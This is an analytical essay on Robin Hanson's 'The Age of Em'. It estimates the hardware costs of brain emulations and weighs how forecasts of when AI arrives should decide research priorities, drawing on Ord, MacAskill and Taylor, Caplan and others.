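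An em needs so many chips mainly because of memory. The computer must store the state of each of the brain's about 170 trillion synapses. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so the memo assumes that the software updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. This greatly reduces the calculations, but the data still fill 1 to 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The lower figure assumes that modellers can discard most of the weakest synapses without changing how the em behaves, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain simulation.

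At $2 an hour for each chip, an em would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Hanson's economy needs ems at roughly $7 an hour. A few thousand ems at the higher prices could not lower wages, make the economy double every month, or supply the million em researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least two million of them.

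The time chips need to exchange signals also limits an em's speed. Each simulation step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so at five times human speed the chips have 20 microseconds per step, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of those. At 1,000 times human speed they would have a tenth of a microsecond, less than a signal needs to cross the network and return. Hanson assumes that an em's cost rises in proportion to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that this holds only while computation is the main cost, because a faster em needs more computation but about the same amount of memory. On today's chips memory is the main cost, so running an em up to five times as fast would add little to the total, and running it much faster would be impossible at any price. A ten-month era would last about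 four subjective years at five times human speed, compared with about 830 at 1,000 times.

### What later hardware could change

Chips designed for ems could be much cheaper. An H100 has far more arithmetic capacity, relative to its memory, than an em needs. By the memo's figures, about 5,000 chips could do the calculations, so adding cheap memory to each could cut the number needed by up to eightfold. Running ems much faster would require a more compact machine, because light travels only 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond. Hanson expects ems to run on specialised hardware, so today's data centres are a poor guide to what he has in mind.

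Developers might also train a smaller neural network to imitate an em. The memo suggests this could work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but expresses much less confidence that the imitation's memories and beliefs would develop as the person's would over years. Hanson's workers need both the short-term behaviour and the long-term development.

A general fall in hardware prices would also help. Suppose the price of computation keeps halving every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, and memory prices keep pace, since AI Impacts found that the two had fallen at roughly similar rates. By 2048, close to Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation, running an em would cost about 1/450 of what it would today. The memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour would fall to about $90, or $18 per subjective hour if the em ran at five times human speed. An employer might pay that for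 a good lawyer. If the first ems came in 2116 instead, hardware might be cheap enough from the start.

Conventional AI runs on the same hardware as ems, so cheaper chips would not make ems more competitive with it. The 20,000 chips that one em needs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model today. In Hanson's scenario, no AI can yet do the work that ems do, so ems only need to cost less than human workers.

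Even then, conventional AI would keep improving between the first em and the first cheap one, which would shorten the era. From the 2048 prices, reaching $7 an hour would take another three to nine years. From the $7,620 that Metaculus forecasters expect, it would take about 25 years. If ems arrived ten years before conventional AI, much or perhaps all of that lead would be gone before they were cheap enough to start Hanson's era.

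## How should arrival dates decide which futures to study?

An unlikely or very short emulation-driven era might still deserve some study, because the stakes would be high and few people are working on it. How much it deserves depends on when conventional AI is likely to arrive. A simple rule for comparing scenarios is

*V* = *P* × *I* × *S* × *L* / *N*

where *V* is the value of adding one researcher and *P* is the probability of the scenario. *I* is the chance that analysis made now will still be informative when the scenario arrives, *S* is what is at stake, *L* is the share of those stakes that early work can change, and *N* is the number of people already studying it. Dividing by *N* assumes that every doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of value. The tenth person to study a scenario then contributes a hundred times as much as the thousandth, which is plausible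 if the first people to arrive take the most useful questions.

### Two scenarios and three sets of dates

Suppose cheap brain emulations (ems) will be available in 2100. If conventional AI takes longer than that, there will be an em era. Otherwise, AI will come first.

| | Em era | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that analysis stays informative (*I*) | 30% | 50% |
| Stakes (*S*) | 1 | 2 |
| Share that early work can change (*L*) | 1% | 1% |
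| People already studying it (*N*) | 20 | 1,000 |

If the two scenarios were equally likely, one more researcher would add 15 times as much value by studying the em era as by studying the alternative, because 50 times as many people already study the alternative. The next table changes only the date distribution for conventional AI. Only the ratios between the values matter.

| View of conventional AI | Chance it takes until after 2100 | Value of one more em researcher | Value of one more AI researcher | Best split of all 1,020 people (em era / AI first) |
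|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries away | 80% | 120 | 2 | 556 / 464 |
| Very uncertain | 15% | 22.5 | 8.5 | 51 / 969 |
| Probably a few years away | 2% | 3 | 9.8 | 6 / 1,014 |

The ranking reverses if the chance of a wait beyond 2100 is below 1 in 16, or about 6%. Metaculus forecasters gave emulation a 1.3% chance of coming first, which is well below that.

The last column shows the split at which moving one person either way would gain nothing. Hanson recommended something similar in his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts. He would list scenarios by probability, divide effort among them in proportion, then adjust a little for how extreme the consequences look. The adjustment has to be small at first because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until somebody has explored it.

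By this reasoning, even a small probability justifies some books. At 2%, the best split assigns six people to the em era, and they could write several. But 14 of the 20 people studying ems in the example should then switch to AI. Hanson complained in 2019 that AI risk took up far too much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future. The example strongly supports him if we use his dates, but it justifies only a few specialists on ems if we use the dates that many forecasters now give.

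### What Hanson claims for his analysis

*Book Review* quotes Hanson as expecting the analysis in *The Age of Em* to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, these figures would imply a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. If the chance is 2%, futures where they hold contribute only 0.6 of the 10 percentage points. To reach 10% overall, the book would then have to inform nearly a tenth of situations in worlds where AI came first.

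Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* quotes Hanson as putting the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". Hanson argues that a scenario can still guide action if it resembles what happens. Sandberg describes Hanson's scenario as a vivid prototype from somewhere in the middle of the range of possibilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, quotes the book's further argument that people can better analyse how to change the future if they first work out what will happen if they do nothing.

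Getting 30% of its predictions right would be respectable for a detailed forecast. Hanson's examples of successful forecasting include a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Alexander checked its 28 predictions and judged eight (29%) at least somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures across the world, but he also wrongly predicted strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q. Hanson's other examples looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and most predicted simple quantities.

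The economist Bryan Caplan was harsher in a 2016 post for Econlib, ranking Hanson in at least the 99th percentile of academics for number of forecasts and around the 20th for accuracy. Caplan believed employers would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong.

McCluskey set a lower standard in *AGI Timelines*. He thought the book would be pretty valuable if an em-dominated world lasted even one subjective decade before something stranger happened, and that its analysis might not be obsolete even then. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective decade takes less than four days of ordinary time. Those days could still matter a great deal if we count the experiences of billions of ems. But ems could hardly come to dominate an economy that quickly, so McCluskey's condition also requires a much longer period in which they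 spread.

### Are futures with people in them just easier to describe?

Alexander suspected that Hanson had chosen the em scenario partly because it makes a good story. In *Star Wars*, human pilots fly fighters that can cross a galaxy, but by 2016 real air forces were already moving away from human pilots. Writers keep the pilots because audiences want characters they can recognise. Hanson's ems are as easy to copy as image files, yet they fall in love, form clans and go on holiday. Alexander expected the future to belong to AI with nothing human about it. He thought that if ems did arrive, their owners would drug and alter them until they were effectively inhuman too.

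If he is right, people who find the em scenario convincing probably overestimate both how likely it is and how much of its detail will stay informative.

Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human traits are useful at work. Breaks make people more productive even when they are already motivated. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who do only the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help maintain those relationships. These traits survived because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects designers to repair and reuse them. His example was Alexander himself, a psychiatrist who also writes long essays in the evenings. He argued that an em economy would have demand for many copies of such a person, pretty much as he is.

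This is a good answer for the first ems, whose makers will understand too little about the brain to remove much of it safely, but a weaker one for later ems. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that if somebody altered an em to do the same work with 10% less computing power, its copies could take over a whole industry, so there would be a lot of money in such research. Hanson gave no assurances about the long term. His reply also doesn't justify the choice of scenario, because the fact that human traits are useful to ems is no reason to expect ems before AI.

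### Planning for early or late arrival

In practice, *I* and *L* both depend on the arrival date, though the example kept them fixed. Somebody preparing for AI in 2028 can study the companies, methods and governments that will probably be involved, while somebody preparing for 2060 can't do that but has time for projects that take decades to produce results.

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, recommends planning for the whole range of possible arrival dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and could do research fast enough to double the pace of scientific progress.

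Ord thinks people who work on AI risk undervalue slow projects. A book takes about five years to write, publish and reach enough readers to have much effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Some slow projects also grow a lot. Giving What We Can, which he helped found in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, now has more than 10,000 members.

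How much to discount a slow project depends heavily on the forecast. A slow project that would do three times as much good as the best quick one remains the better choice until the chance of finishing too late exceeds two thirds. If Ord's dates are right, the slow project is clearly the better choice. Someone who expects AI to replace the best human researchers during 2027 should probably choose the quick one.

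Greenblatt, commenting on Ord's essay, argued that most people should prepare for early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thought that few people were ready for that, that the danger was greater if AI came soon, and that it was easier to aim work at a world that had changed little. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, added that people can switch to slower plans if AI is delayed, but can't rush a movement or an international agreement at the last moment. He suggested acting on the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived, rather than the median.

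In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people who work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would also have eight more years to act, so each extra person might matter less.

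MacAskill and Taylor also estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

| Full automation of AI research | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both rate 2035 highest. They worry that an early date would let a handful of people seize power, and that a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. By their figures, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as preventing one in 2027. They admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the exact ratios deserve little trust.

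Their advice depends on what a person can contribute. Researchers who already know the field and want to prevent a takeover should concentrate on early dates, while funders should plan for around 2035, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the world that follows should tentatively plan for 2045. Dividing the work this way seems more useful than choosing a single date, and the same approach applies to studying scenarios. Unlike advice about a particular company's models, general theory about societies of software workers would still be useful if those workers arrived late.

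### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson told AI Impacts that most work on AI safety was premature. He compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war or addiction to social media. They would have known almost nothing about either problem, and their descendants would have had far more resources to solve it. Safety work also tends to need a concrete design. Engineers can check a nuclear plant by asking what happens if a particular pipe bursts, but they can do little with an abstract description of a plant.

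He allowed one exception, which was that people would have to prepare in advance if AI could go from harmless to unstoppable very suddenly, but he thought such a jump unlikely. Otherwise he wanted between a dozen and a hundred people to keep asking whether it was time to start, and perhaps a system for tracking progress so that they would notice when it was.

Hanson said people should build a field only shortly before they need it, so his argument depends almost entirely on when AI arrives. Ord recalls that ten years ago Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Suppose a field takes about ten years to grow. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the time to start was about 2020, a few months after Hanson gave the interview, but people could wait until 2140 if it arrives in 2150, the date he later gave. Safety researchers also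 have concrete designs to study now, because they can test the systems that companies are selling. So if AI is near, the work is no longer premature by Hanson's own standard.

Hanson feared that decades of false alarms would teach the public to ignore a true one, and this concern applies whatever the arrival date. Ord expects some of this dismissal in 2027, because many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction rather than an illustration.

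### How much good would emulation research do?

Building ems would cost billions, far more than the few salaries needed to study an em society. The 2026 LessWrong memo estimated how much the risk of human extinction, or something comparably bad, would fall if money were spent on emulation before human-level AI arrives. It assumes that ems help only if the world halts AI development until they are ready.

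After AI arrives, a human emulation would take about 12 months. According to the memo, $100 million spent now would shorten this by about 0.3 months, or nine days. Those nine days matter only if the halt would have collapsed during them. If it has the same chance of collapsing every month, the probability of that is at most

0.3 / (*e* × 12) ≈ 0.9%

where *e* is about 2.718. The maximum applies only if the halt would last 12 months on average, so the memo uses 0.3%. It then multiplies this by a 1% chance that ems would be useful for safety and that the world would agree to a halt, and by the 10 percentage points of risk that ems might remove. The result is 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million.

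| Spending | Time saved | Risk reduction per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 0.015 percentage points |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.003 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.0005 percentage points |

The memo concludes that $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion would not. More money achieves little because advanced AI would redo most of the early work, and do it better. The most important number is the 1%, which is a guess. Raising it to 10% would multiply every figure in the last column by ten.

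Both assumptions depend on AI arriving within about twenty years. If Hanson's old dates were right, no AI would replace the early research, and ems could arrive first without a halt. The memo also counts only safety during the arrival of advanced AI, so people who want ems for other reasons could reasonably value the research much more.

### Which conclusions apply to AI workers?

Much of Hanson's economics follows from ems being software, so it applies to conventional AI too. Forethought says that once an AI can do a job, employers can take on as many equally skilled AI workers as they can pay for, without having to search for them. Alexander illustrates another practice in Hanson's scenario with an em surgeon who gets one good night's sleep. The hospital then starts every shift with a fresh copy of the rested surgeon and deletes it when it tires. AI agents already work rather like this,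 since many copies of one model start from the same state and stop when the task is done. Hanson noted that in many jobs workers become more useful as they learn about customers, tools and suppliers, which limits the use of disposable copies of ems or AIs.

Falling wages carry over less directly. An em can do nearly any mental job a person can, so copying pushes most wages down at about the same time. Conventional AI acquires its abilities unevenly. Coey (2026) models this with two tasks, *A*, which AI can do, and *B*, which it can't. Output is the smaller of the two amounts:

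*Y* = min(*A*, *B*)

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, 50 on task *A* and 50 on task *B*. Each worker produces one unit, and each finished product needs one unit of both, so output is 50. If AI then does *A* for almost nothing, all 100 people can move to *B*, and output doubles. With strong competition for workers, their wages double too. Wages fall towards the cost of hardware only when AI can do *B* as well. Hanson's conclusion could therefore be right about wages once AI can do both tasks, but badly wrong about the years before then. Who receives the money also differs, because ems earn wages, whereas payment for an AI's work goes to its owner.

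Hanson's argument for very fast growth doesn't require human minds. Part of it is that 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. In his first review for Econlib, Caplan objects that zoning laws, scarce resources or any essential task that machines do badly could hold growth back, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. His objections apply equally to AI. But an em made from a skilled mechanic would already know how to use its hands and could control a robot body fairly soon, while conventional AI is still poor at physical work. Growth might therefore take longer to speed up after AI than after ems.

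The social detail in Hanson's book depends on ems having human minds, and so does part of its reassurance about what happens to biological people. Hanson hoped that ems would leave human property alone because they would depend on the same laws and financial systems and have social ties to humans. Caplan doubted that this would protect anyone for long. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance of a seizure that year would be about 40%. AI workers might also depend on human laws, but they would have no parents or old friends among humans.

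The book also covers biological humans very little, which is a problem for readers who expect AI first. In another post for Econlib (2016), Caplan estimated that humans get about 2% of the book, and thought that an author who was truly neutral about whether ems are people would have given humans half.
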